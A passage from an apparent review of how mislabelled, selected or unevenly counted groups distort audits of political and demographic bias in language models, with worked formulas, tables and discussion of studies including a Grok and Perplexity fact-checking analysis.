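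Using a language model to simulate the answers of Black Republicans missing from a survey panel works much less well. When a prompt gave two traits, the models mostly answered as if it had given only one. They most often ignored race and religion, although those traits have the strongest influence on people's real opinions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignored one of the traits about as often as older models did.

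### The evenly-spread-answers objection

A model that ignores the question can still look closer to some groups than to others. If it answers yes half the time regardless of the question, it scores 0.95 with a group that splits 55–45 and 0.60 with one that splits 90–10. Over many questions, it will appear to best represent the groups that are most evenly divided.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue that this explains much of what audits such as OpinionQA found. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey covering sex, health insurance, income and other topics. People's answers divide much more evenly on some of these questions than on others. Americans are split almost equally between men and women, for example, but very few have given birth in the past year.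 The models' answers hardly reflected these differences. They depended more on the order and labels of the options, and the models tended to favour whichever option was labelled A.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different orders of the options, models without instruction training split their answers almost perfectly evenly among the options on every question. Instruction-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to those of the American population. GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the population on only 6 of the 25 questions.

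They then reexamined the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and found that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the higher its alignment score. Three large chat models from Meta's Llama family were exceptions before the correction for answer order. The low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic respondents whom OpinionQA had found closest to the early models had the most evenly spread answers in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models matched badly, had the least evenly spread answers.

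The objection is convincing for the early models, but it can explain a gap only when one group is more evenly divided than the other. In the mask example, 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives said yes, so a model that answers at random is equally far from both, and a lean towards liberals must have another cause.

Some models also have the opposite fault of concentrating too heavily on one option. Text-davinci-003 usually gave one option a probability above 99%, and a model like that looks closest to groups that mostly agree on its answer. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo more often failed to match people on questions where their answers were more spread out, the reverse of what random answering would produce. But when Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked models to divide 1,000 imaginary respondents among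 the options, the answers were more spread out than real ones. Which groups look closest to a model seems to depend on the model and on how the auditor asks.

Suh and colleagues compared language models with a baseline that spreads answers evenly across the options. Averaged over groups in OpinionQA, the baseline's distance from people's real answers was 0.178. Llama 2 7B, prompted to answer as each group, was barely better at 0.173, while the larger Llama 3 70B reached 0.138. Training the larger model on other Pew surveys reduced its distance to 0.094.

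The objection could also explain a result about reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025; not the Yang who studied AI search citations) applied the OpinionQA score to seven of them. The scores differed a lot between models, but the order of the groups was similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to Southerners and people with less education, and were also close to people on low incomes. Yang is concerned that a shared ranking could pass the same bias on to many chatbots. That may happen, but seven models that spread their answers fairly evenly would also rank the groups alike, because they would all be compared with the same respondents. An auditor could check this by scoring an even spread of answers against every group and seeing whether it produces the same ranking.

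### Answers taken together

All these scores are calculated one question at a time, so they can miss how opinions fit together. If half a group supports both lower taxes and an abortion ban, and the other half opposes both, a model that answers each question at random gets a perfect score on both questions. But half of its pairs of answers support one policy and oppose the other, a combination nobody in the group holds.

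Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce the way survey answers rise and fall together from group to group. They used 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. A model trained on posts from forums for each group came closer to people's answers on individual questions. A model that was only told which group to imitate reproduced the correlations between answers slightly better, but neither model reproduced them well. Each correlation is calculated from only ten groups, some of which overlap, so the second model's slight advantage may not hold for other groups.

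*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with data from six countries. Some of the setups that scored best on individual questions repeatedly produced typical respondents, whose answers varied less than real people's, especially on social and political topics.

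## How wrong labels hide or create a difference

When someone is given the wrong label, their answers or treatment count towards the wrong group's average. If there are enough wrong labels, the two groups' averages move closer together and an audit can miss a real difference. An audit can also find a difference that doesn't exist if one group's labels are much less precise than the other's, or if the people with wrong labels are unusual in what the auditor measures.

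### The gap between two averages

Consider an audit that compares groups A and B on one outcome, with true averages μ(A) and μ(B). Let π(A) be the precision of the A label, the share of people labelled A who really belong to A, and let π(B) be the precision of the B label. Assume for now that errors are unrelated to the outcome, so that the people who get each label, rightly or wrongly, are typical of the group they really belong to. The auditor then measures these averages:

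$$m(A) = \pi(A)\,\mu(A) + [1-\pi(A)]\,\mu(B)$$

$$m(B) = \pi(B)\,\mu(B) + [1-\pi(B)]\,\mu(A)$$

Subtracting the second from the first and collecting terms gives

$$m(A) - m(B) = [\pi(A) + \pi(B) - 1]\,[\mu(A) - \mu(B)]$$

The measured gap is the true gap times a multiplier, which is the sum of the two groups' label precisions minus 1. The multiplier is 1 if every label is right and 0 if the labels carry no information. For example, if 30% of people belong to A, random labels have precisions of 30% and 70%, which add up to 1. Under this assumption, wrong labels can shrink a gap but can't create one, and they can't reverse one unless they are worse than random.

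In the moderation example, the model left up 95% of harmless posts by white authors and 92% of those by Black authors. If the labels are as precise as in the North Carolina voter data, 86% for the white label and 74% for the Black label, the multiplier is 0.60 and the measured gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8. With 1,000 posts from each group, a 3-point gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but a 1.8-point gap would not. The auditor would need nearly three times as many posts to make up for the labeling errors.

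The formula doesn't include recall. A method that finds only one conservative in five still measures the gap correctly if its labels are correct and the people it finds are typical of conservatives. However, the people it finds are often not typical.

Base rates affect the multiplier because precision depends on them. For the 1,000 social media users in the first example, both precisions were 80%, so the multiplier was 0.60. On the platform with half as many conservatives, the precisions were 60% for the conservative label and 91% for the liberal one, so the multiplier was 0.51. A true gap of 10 points would look like 6.0 points on the first platform and 5.1 on the second. An auditor comparing the platforms might wrongly conclude that the model treats people more equally on the second one.

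Audits of online advertising have the same problem. To test whether a platform favours one group, an auditor buys two ads, such as ads for jobs that attract different groups, runs them at the same time for the same audience, and compares who sees each one. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied what happens when the auditor has to infer the audience's race. They used simulated ads, which let them set the true skew. Without a correction for labelling errors, the audit missed skew when the ads reached few people or the skew was small. They say both conditions are common in practice.

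Wrong labels can also make an auditor rank models in the wrong order. This may be less of a concern with two groups, because the same labels can multiply every model's gap by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) found a case where the ranking did change. It inferred race from surnames in COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions of reoffending. The inferred labels showed racial gaps as small as 0.02 where the true gaps were above 0.10. They also made one type of prediction model, the random forest, look fairer than another, the decision tree, when the reverse was true.

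Zhu and colleagues prove that, with two groups and labelling errors unrelated to the outcome, the measured gap is off by at most the true gap times the sum of the two mislabelled shares, which matches the gap formula. Such errors would have shrunk both models' gaps equally, so they can't explain the reversal by themselves. The surname errors were probably related to the predictions, although chance or a third racial group could also have contributed.

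### When the result is an alignment score

An alignment score compares each group with a model instead of comparing the groups with each other, so the gap formula doesn't generally apply to it. On a yes-or-no question, the OpinionQA score is one minus the difference between the model's share of yes answers and the group's. If 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives say yes, a model that says yes 50% of the time is 20 points from each group and scores 0.80 with both.

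Now suppose the liberal label has a precision of 0.98 and the conservative label a precision of 0.60. Among people labelled liberal, 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 30% = 69.2% say yes. Among people labelled conservative, 0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 70% = 46% say yes. The model scores 0.808 with the labelled liberals and 0.96 with the labelled conservatives. The auditor would report that a balanced model leans conservative by 0.152, even though the labelling errors are unrelated to anyone's answer.

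The table shows the same calculation for other models, with scores for liberals first. The lean is the difference between the two scores.

| Model says yes | True scores | True lean | Scores with labelled groups | Reported lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.70, 0.90 | Conservative, 0.20 | 0.708, 0.940 | Conservative, 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.80, 0.80 | None | 0.808, 0.960 | Conservative, 0.152 |
| 55% | 0.85, 0.75 | Liberal, 0.10 | 0.858, 0.910 | Conservative, 0.052 |
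| 60% | 0.90, 0.70 | Liberal, 0.20 | 0.908, 0.860 | Liberal, 0.048 |
| 80% | 0.90, 0.50 | Liberal, 0.40 | 0.892, 0.660 | Liberal, 0.232 |

The same labels make one model's lean look larger than it is, make another appear to lean when it doesn't, reverse the direction of a third's lean, and hide most of a fourth's. Any model that answers yes between 50% and 57.6% of the time leans liberal but would appear to lean conservative. The gap formula works only for the fourth model, which answers yes more often than either group. Its measured lean is 0.232 instead of 0.40, or 0.58 times the true value, as the formula predicts.

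For a model whose answers fall between those of the two labelled groups, a little algebra gives a different rule. If *y*(L) and *y*(C) are the true shares of liberals and conservatives who say yes, and a positive lean is a liberal one, then

$$\text{reported lean} = \text{true lean} - [\pi(L)-\pi(C)]\,[y(L)-y(C)]$$

Here the shift is 0.38 × 0.40 = 0.152. The shift depends on the difference between the two precisions, not on how low they are. If both labels had a precision of 0.79, the same average, the balanced model would still look balanced. The model at 60% would still show its full lean of 0.20, though its scores with both groups would be too high.

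Precision often differs between groups. On a platform with 70 Democrats for every 30 Republicans, the error rates for correspondence analysis of follows gave a precision of 95% for Democrats and 68% for Republicans. On this question, those labels would make a balanced model seem to lean towards Republicans by about 0.11.

### Why mixing tends to raise the scores

Most of the scores in the table went up when the labels got worse, sometimes by a lot. This happens because the Wasserstein distance is convex. If a labelled group is a mixture of two real groups, *G* and *H*, then the model's distance *d* from the mixture is no greater than the weighted average of its distances from the two:

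$$d\big(P,\ \pi G + (1-\pi)H\big) \le \pi\, d(P,G) + (1-\pi)\, d(P,H)$$

where *P* is the model's distribution and π is the share of the mixture that comes from *G*. The alignment score with the mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of the two separate scores. It is higher when the model lies between the groups, because answers that are too liberal for one group and too conservative for the other partly cancel. The balanced model scored 0.80 with real liberals and 0.80 with real conservatives, but 0.96 with a mixture of them.

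Mixing can raise or lower a score. The model that answers yes 80% of the time scores slightly lower with the labelled liberals than with the real ones, because the few conservatives mislabelled as liberals are much further from its answers. Sampling noise tends to lower scores, especially for small groups and accurate models. A small group with imprecise labels has both problems, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

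The Jensen–Shannon divergence is convex too. But He and colleagues used its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, and the square root of a convex measure may not be convex. For example, a model that always says no scores 1 with a group that always says no and 0 with a group that always says yes, so its average is 0.50. With an even mixture of the two groups, it scores only 0.44. Mixing groups can therefore lower the score below the average when a model gives extreme answers, and an auditor who uses the score has to check the particular case.

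In the yes-or-no example, the square-root score behaves much like the Wasserstein score. The balanced model scores 0.83 with both real liberals and real conservatives. With the labelled groups, it scores 0.83 for liberals and 0.97 for conservatives, a false conservative lean of 0.13. The model in the mask example, which says yes 60% of the time, scored 0.91 with liberals and 0.74 with conservatives. With these labels it would score 0.92 and 0.88, so most of its liberal lean would disappear.

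Wrong labels also raise the score between the two human groups, which He and colleagues used as their baseline. In the mask example, the same labelling errors would raise it from 0.66 to 0.80. This is a reason for caution about their finding that nearly every model was further from both sides than the sides were from each other. Many of the models were more cheerful than either group, and when a model lies outside both groups, mixing the groups generally raises the baseline more than it raises the model's own scores. Better labels would lower the baseline, though it is hard to say by how much.

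### Large groups spill into small ones

When a small share of a large group is mislabelled, those members can make up most of a smaller group. On the topic of abortion rights and access, He and colleagues had 2,054,856 tweets labelled liberal and 71,246 labelled conservative. If the tweets labelled liberal are the 98% of liberal tweets that the method got right, and the other 2% were labelled conservative, then 41,936 of the tweets labelled conservative, or about 59%, would actually be liberal.

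The 2% is illustrative, since He and colleagues don't give an error rate for their labels. But the calculation shows how much the damage depends on the topic:

| Topic | Labelled liberal | Labelled conservative | Liberal share of the conservative set if 2% of liberal tweets are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternal health and abortion | 368,214 | 7,919 | 95% |
| Abortion rights and access | 2,054,856 | 71,246 | 59% |
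| Women's reproductive rights | 3,924,108 | 160,381 | 50% |
| Mask mandates | 323,600 | 77,570 | 9% |
| Fetal rights debate | 216,710 | 309,476 | 1% |

The counts also limit how high the error rate could be. If the liberal labels are right, at most 3.4% of liberal tweets on abortion rights can be in the conservative set, because that many would fill it. An auditor could therefore truthfully say that the method labels more than 96% of liberal tweets on this topic correctly, even if the conservative reference group were mostly liberals. If 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives agreed with a statement, then at the 2% error rate 54% of the supposed conservatives would agree with it.

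Errors in these data are also clustered by user, because the method labels users and then gives each tweet its author's label. One mislabelled person who posts 500 times adds 500 tweets to the wrong side. On a topic with only a few thousand tweets labelled conservative, a handful of such people could determine the overall tone of that group.

He et al. found a significant lean on COVID-19 but not on abortion, and suggested that the models' training text explained the difference. Mislabelling may also have contributed. Five of the abortion topics they kept have more than 20 liberal tweets for every conservative one, while no COVID-19 topic has as many as 17. On those five abortion topics, a small error rate would make the two reference groups so similar that a model could hardly lean towards either. But several other abortion topics are fairly balanced, and a strong lean should have been visible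 there, so mislabelling is at most part of the explanation.

The liberal lean on COVID-19 is harder to attribute to random errors. Liberal tweets outnumber conservative ones on all 26 topics, so the conservative label probably has the lower precision. Random errors would then shrink a real liberal lean or create a false conservative one. A false liberal lean would require errors related to tone.

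### Errors that depend on the outcome

Such errors are plausible when people are labelled by the links they post. A liberal who posts many conservative links is probably posting them to complain. In a hypothetical sample, half of all liberals' tweets and half of all conservatives' tweets are angry, but 80% of mislabelled liberals' tweets are. If mislabelled liberals wrote 59% of the tweets labelled conservative, 68% of the tweets with that label would be angry. The auditor would find that conservatives are much angrier than liberals when there is no difference, and a model that writes cheerful text would seem to lean liberal.

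The gap formula fails here because it treats people with wrong labels as typical of their real group. Without that assumption, the average for people labelled A is

$$m(A) = \pi(A)\,\mu(A \to A) + [1-\pi(A)]\,\mu(B \to A)$$

where μ(A → A) is the average outcome for members of A with the correct label and μ(B → A) is the average for members of B labelled A. The measured gap can be smaller or larger than the true one, or have the opposite sign. Precision alone no longer tells the auditor which.

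Chen and colleagues use an invented lender to show how far off the result can be. Two neighbourhoods have 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points.

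An auditor who knows only people's addresses labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged. Both labels have a precision of 70%, so the gap formula predicts a measured gap of 0.40 × 40 = 16 points. But the auditor measures 100 points, because the mislabelled people are exactly those whose outcomes are unusual for their group: the disadvantaged people whom the lender approves and the advantaged people whom it rejects.

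In a second example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of disadvantaged applicants and 70% of advantaged applicants in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in the poor one. The advantaged group's overall approval rate is still 10 points higher, because more of its members live in the rich neighbourhood. Using address to label the groups increases the measured gap from the actual 10 points to 46.

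Xin and colleagues found the same effect in real data on the 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race they had compared with labels based on names and addresses. They matched each voter with the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. All premiums were for the same car and a driver with a clean record, so racial gaps could come only from differences in ZIP code, age and gender.

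They then measured each group's gap with white voters in three ways. One comparison used self-reported race. Another used the inferred labels but replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's real group. This removes any link between the errors and the premiums beyond race itself, so it shows the effect of mixing alone. The last comparison used the inferred labels with the actual premiums, as an auditor without self-reports would have to. The gaps are in dollars a month:

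| Compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 2.655 | 1.712 | 3.421 |
| Hispanic voters | 3.546 | 2.524 | 3.323 |
| Asian voters | 2.041 | 1.677 | 1.765 |

Mixing alone would have hidden about a third of the gap between Black and white voters. (The two-group formula gives 1.59, close to the 1.712 that Xin and colleagues found with five groups.) But with the actual premiums, the measured gap was 29% too large, because labels based on addresses partly reflect the type of neighbourhood, and premiums vary by neighbourhood. This effect outweighed the mixing for Black voters but not for Hispanic or Asian voters, whose measured gaps were still too small.

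Statistical controls didn't correct the overestimate. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap between Black and white voters was 2.272 with inferred race, again about 30% larger than the 1.736 with self-reported race.

The North Carolina data are close to a worst case, because the premiums and the labels both depend on the address. The link between labels and outcomes should be weaker in an audit of how politely a chatbot replies to people with different surnames. It could be as strong in an audit that infers ideology from the wording of tweets and then compares the tone of those tweets.

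### Hard labels

Some labelling errors come from turning probabilities into labels. If 100 voters each have a 30% probability of being Black, about 30 of them are Black, but a rule that picks the most likely group labels none of them Black. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in the race labels of TargetSmart's voter file, which follow essentially that rule. Among 6.4 million North Carolina voters, the share labelled Black was 28.2% lower than the share who had described themselves as Black. TargetSmart's probabilities were too low, which accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and picking the most likely group accounted for the other 11.9.

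Better probabilities would therefore fix only part of the undercount. Dong and colleagues prove that even the best possible probabilities lead to this kind of bias unless they identify everyone's group with certainty. The rule tends to overcount the largest group, which in most states is white voters. In Hawaii it overcounted Asian voters, and in Washington, DC, it overcounted Black voters.

Labelling only people above a high cut-off, such as 80%, made the undercount in North Carolina worse. A high cut-off can also make a measured gap less accurate, as Chen and colleagues found with about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The applicants had reported their race, so the true gaps in approval were known. The researchers then estimated each applicant's race without those reports, using the racial make-up of the local census tract as the probabilities.

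With hard labels, the estimated gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants were too large, and they tended to grow as the cut-off rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Over the same range, the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%. At a high cut-off, only applicants in overwhelmingly Black tracts were labelled Black, and lenders approved Black applicants less often there than elsewhere. The estimate for white applicants was about right, so nearly all of the error came from the other groups.

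A low cut-off gave better estimates here, but Chen and colleagues warn against treating that as a rule, because two errors offset each other. Black applicants in mostly Black tracts had unusually low approval rates, which made the gap look too large. The white applicants mislabelled as Black had higher approval rates than their Black neighbours, which made it look smaller. These errors might not cancel with a different lender or in a different area. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, the hard labels could make the gap look too large or too small, depending on the cut-off.

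Instead of labelling applicants, Chen and colleagues also tried counting each one partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities. This underestimated the gaps. Within most tracts, lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and a method that gives all neighbours the same probabilities misses this difference.

Hard labels also make a wrong result look more certain than it is. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, simulated 8,000 people in four groups, with sound probabilities for each person, and repeated the exercise 400 times. The test was whether a 95% confidence interval, a range that should include the true value in 95% of repeated studies, really did so. For the comparison between groups that was hardest to estimate, Kurbucz obtained these results:

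| What the analysis used | How often the interval included the true value |
|---|---|
| The probabilities themselves | 95% |
| Probabilities rounded to steps of 0.2 | 91% |
| A label only if its probability was at least 0.6 | 53% |
| The most likely group | 1% |

The interval based on the most likely group was 39% narrower than the correct one, but it was centred on the wrong value. More data would make this worse, because the interval would keep narrowing around the same wrong value.

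In a simpler case, everyone has either an 80% or a 20% probability of belonging to A. The average outcomes of these two sets of people differ by 0.6 (80% minus 20%) times the true gap. Using hard labels means treating the two sets as pure groups, so this smaller difference is mistaken for the gap. An analysis that uses the probabilities recovers the true gap by dividing the difference by 0.6.

On real data the advantage of probabilities is less consistent. Kurbucz estimated racial gaps in turnout among 464,700 voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, using only census figures on race by surname, and compared the results with self-reported race. After adjustment for precinct, the true gap between Hispanic and white voters was −0.551 standard deviations. The estimate was −0.454 with hard labels and −0.520 with probabilities. For Asian voters the true gap was −0.525, and the estimates were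 −0.428 and −0.524. But for Black voters the true gap was only −0.076, and the estimate was worse with probabilities (−0.011) than with hard labels (−0.040). National surname figures don't exactly fit one county, and the resulting error can hide a small gap even if it barely changes the estimate of a large one.

Using probabilities doesn't help when the evidence for the trait also affects the outcome. In a second test, Kurbucz predicted race from occupation, family role and similar facts about 30,162 people, then estimated racial gaps in the share with high incomes. In one weighted comparison, the estimated gap was −0.584, while the true gap was −0.079. Occupation affects income whatever a person's race, so the analysis attributed income differences between jobs to race.

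## How leaving people out changes the result

An auditor can get the wrong result even when every label is correct, because labels based on links and follows go mostly to the most politically active members of each group.

Suppose 60% of all liberals and 40% of all conservatives would answer yes to a question, and a model answers yes half the time. The model is 10 points from each group, so it scores 0.90 with both on the OpinionQA measure. But only a third of each group is vocal enough about politics to be labelled, and among those people 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives say yes. The auditor therefore finds that the model is 30 points from each group, three times the true distance, and scores 0.70 with both. The model matches the people without labels, who split evenly on the question.

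Checking the labels would not reveal the problem, because their precision is 100%. Other models get misleading results too (scores with liberals come first):

| Model says yes | True scores | True lean | Scores with vocal users | Reported lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90, 0.90 | None | 0.70, 0.70 | None |
| 60% | 1.00, 0.80 | Liberal, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.60 | Liberal, 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.90, 0.70 | Liberal, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.50 | Liberal, 0.40 |
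| 80% | 0.80, 0.60 | Liberal, 0.20 | 1.00, 0.40 | Liberal, 0.60 |

The model that answers yes 60% of the time matches liberals as a whole but scores only 0.80 when compared with the labelled liberals, while the model that answers yes 80% of the time gets a perfect score. A developer who used this audit to make a model more representative of liberals would instead train it to agree with the most outspoken ones.

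Selection can also make a balanced model appear to lean if it affects one side more than the other. If the labelled liberals were typical (60% yes) and the labelled conservatives were the vocal ones (20% yes), the balanced model would score 0.90 for liberals and 0.70 for conservatives, a false liberal lean of 0.20.

The size of the error depends on how much more likely a person with one answer is to get a label than a person with the other:

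$$\frac{y'}{1-y'} = \frac{y}{1-y} \times \frac{r_{\text{yes}}}{r_{\text{no}}}$$

Here *y* is the share of the whole group that says yes, *y*′ is the share of its labelled members who say yes, and the *r*'s are the shares of yes-sayers and no-sayers who get a label. In the example, liberals who say yes are 2.7 times as likely to get a label as liberals who say no. Even a ratio of 1.5 would raise the liberal figure from 60% to 69% and nearly double the balanced model's distance from liberals.

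### Thresholds, cut-offs and missing moderates

Raising the minimum number of links or follows usually makes the labels more accurate but the labelled people less typical. An auditor who looks only at precision will therefore see an improvement, even if the alignment scores are getting worse.

Keeping only people at the two ends of a score has a similar effect, and uneven cut-offs can make the effect stronger for one group. In the pandemic study by Rao and colleagues, people labelled liberal could have some links to the other side's news, but people labelled conservative could have none. If people who read only their own side's news have stronger views, the labelled conservatives were less typical of their group than the labelled liberals were of theirs. CommunityLM's thresholds were stricter for Democrats, which could have the opposite effect.

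Auditors who want to compare liberals with conservatives can reasonably drop moderates and independents, since a true moderate is neither. But a firm liberal who reads widely can also score near the middle, and dropping her makes the liberal group more extreme.

Leaving out real moderates can mislead an auditor who draws conclusions about people in general. Suppose 30% of the country is liberal, 30% conservative, and the other 40% splits evenly on the question in the first example. Half the country says yes, so the balanced model matches the country exactly. An auditor who had data only from vocal liberals and conservatives might report that the model doesn't reflect public opinion.

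### Counting posts instead of people

Labelling everyone doesn't solve the problem if the auditor then counts posts, because people who post a lot count many times. In the abortion data, Rao and colleagues report that liberals averaged 11.60 tweets each and conservatives 7.22. Liberals were therefore 79% of the users but wrote about 86% of the tweets. (These averages imply nearly 12 million tweets, so they must cover more than the 3.5 million original tweets that the study analysed. They fit the collection that He and colleagues used.)

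That difference matters to anyone who pools all the tweets to describe the abortion debate. It doesn't by itself distort an alignment score, because the auditor summarizes each group separately. What matters for the score is whether the busiest liberals differ from other liberals, and likewise for conservatives:

$$m_{\text{posts}} = m_{\text{people}} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n, y)}{\bar n}$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of posts a person writes, *n̄* is its average, and *y* is the share of that person's posts that are angry. The covariance, Cov(*n*, *y*), is positive if people who post more are angrier.

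For example, an average of 11.60 tweets per liberal could mean that 10% of liberals wrote 80 tweets each and the other 90% wrote four each. The 10% would then have written 69% of the liberal tweets. If 70% of their tweets were angry, compared with 40% of the other liberals' tweets, the average liberal would be angry in 43% of tweets, but 61% of all liberal tweets would be angry. Suppose conservatives all tweeted equally often and were also angry in 43% of their tweets. An auditor who counted tweets would then find that the share of angry tweets was 18 percentage points higher for liberals, although the average person on each side was equally angry.

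He and colleagues averaged tone over the tweets in each topic, then averaged the topic scores. The second step gives every topic the same weight, so 1,100 conservative tweets about government and health policies counted as much as 207,129 about lockdown rules. Two of the abortion topics, adoption and alternatives to abortion, have the same number of liberal tweets (183,936) and the same number of conservative tweets (51,125). They probably contain the same tweets, which would then count twice in the average.

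Counting posts is right for some questions. A moderation model processes posts, and someone scrolling through Twitter sees far more from users who post often. But a claim that conservatives are angry is about people, so an auditor needs to count people to support it.

Counting replies and counting accounts can give similar results. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of toxic replies on X, found 756,671 replies from Republican-labelled accounts to Democrats' posts and 205,607 from Democrat-labelled accounts to Republicans' posts. The Republican-labelled group sent 3.7 times as many replies from 3.6 times as many accounts, so a few very active Republican-labelled accounts can't be the main reason for the imbalance.

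### The partisan baseline again

He and colleagues found that nearly every model scored below the partisan baseline, which is the score liberals and conservatives get when compared with each other. Mislabelling raises this baseline, but selecting vocal users can lower it by widening the gap between the two sides. In the opening example, the two sides are 20 points apart among everyone and 60 points apart among vocal users.

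The errors from mislabelling people and from leaving out the quiet majority can cancel out. If a third of the labels on each side of the vocal sample were wrong, 60% of the people labelled liberal and 40% of those labelled conservative would say yes, which matches the true figures for all liberals and all conservatives. A plausible baseline is therefore not evidence that the labels are good or the sample is typical.

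Vocal users on both sides may also differ from quieter people in the same way, for example by being angrier. Suppose 20% of tweets by liberals in general are angry, compared with 40% for conservatives in general and 10% for a model. The model is 10 points from liberals, while conservatives are 20 points from them. If the rate is 30 points higher among vocal users on both sides, their figures are 50% and 70%. The two sides are still 20 points apart, but the model is now 40 points from liberals and 60 from conservatives. This would produce He and colleagues' result even if every user were labeled correctly.

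That possibility deserves some weight because the tested chat models expressed much less anger than Twitter users did. The result may still hold for liberals and conservatives who rarely tweet, but the data can't show it. He and colleagues list their reliance on Twitter as a limitation but don't discuss mislabelled or unlabelled users.

To tell which way these errors shift the comparison overall, researchers would need a validation sample that includes people the link method couldn't label. A sample of only labelled users would reveal wrong labels but not how the missing people differ from the labelled ones.

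### Republicans' posts and the fact-checking bots

An audit can leave out posts as well as people. X users can ask AI bots to fact-check a post, and an auditor who studies the answers sees only the posts that users asked about. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to two bots, Grok and Perplexity, from February to September 2025. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Users of both parties were more likely to request checks on Republicans' posts.

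The abstract doesn't explain how the researchers assigned party. They probably used a method close to one they had published a year earlier in a study of Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections to posts and rate each other's. That study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used two methods, including Barberá's model, to score people's politics from the accounts they followed. If the two labels disagreed or one was missing, the researchers used GPT-4o mini to infer the person's politics from their 500 most recent tweets. They kept only people for whom at least two of the three methods agreed.

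This procedure has no category for independents. On Barberá's scale, anyone above 1 counted as a Republican and everyone else as a Democrat. The combined rule also gives a larger difference between the parties. Under it, Republicans had 2.3 times as many posts flagged as misleading as Democrats did, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 times under the two follow-based methods alone. GPT-4o mini may also have treated a false claim as a sign that its author was a Republican, which would make the labels depend partly on what the study was measuring. But Republicans' posts were flagged more often in all three versions, so the labels are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

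If the party labels are broadly right, the bots' ratings could reflect bias against Republicans, meaning that the bots judge a Republican's post more harshly than an equally accurate post by a Democrat. Grok and Perplexity come from different companies and gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts they both checked, yet they showed the same partisan pattern. A quirk of one company's training is therefore a less likely explanation, but the bots could still share a bias through their sources. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, reports that Grok relies on mainstream sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters.

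Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, provides some evidence against an anti-Republican bias in Grok. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 572 Republican politicians with Wikipedia's. In 89% of cases, Grokipedia's wording was more typical of a conservative author than Wikipedia's, while the two encyclopedias' biographies of Democrats hardly differed on average. But writing an encyclopedia is a different task from checking a post, and the comparison didn't cover Perplexity.

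Comparing the bots with human fact-checkers would be a more direct test. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a September 2026 revision of the study, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), Grok's agreement rate was 57.9% on 188 posts, compared with 59.3% among the fact-checkers. These rates combine posts from both parties, so an auditor looking for bias would have to compare the bots' mistakes on Republicans' posts with their mistakes on Democrats' posts. With 50 posts from each party, a difference in agreement rates would have to be about 20 points to be statistically significant.

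The bots may also be detecting a real difference in accuracy, and the evidence for this is stronger. X displays a Community Note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In the earlier study by Renault and colleagues, Republicans had written 60% of the posts with proposed notes but 70% of those whose notes were rated helpful. If Democrats had simply been targeting their opponents, requiring this agreement should have reduced the imbalance. A larger number of Republican posts doesn't explain the imbalance either, since Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample running to November 2024.

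*Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* looked at politicians, whose parties are known, and found that untrustworthy sites made up 11.3% of Republicans' links in 2020–2022 and 0.3% of Democrats' links. The ratings of those sites could be biased, and politicians may not resemble ordinary users. Still, the result is in the same direction as the Community Notes result, which relied on different judges and a different way of assigning party.

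The way users choose which posts to ask about could make the difference between the parties look larger or smaller than it is. If users asked about Republicans' posts twice as often but chose them without regard to accuracy, the number of Republican posts rated inaccurate would double, but the share would stay the same. The share would change only if users were better at picking out one party's false posts.

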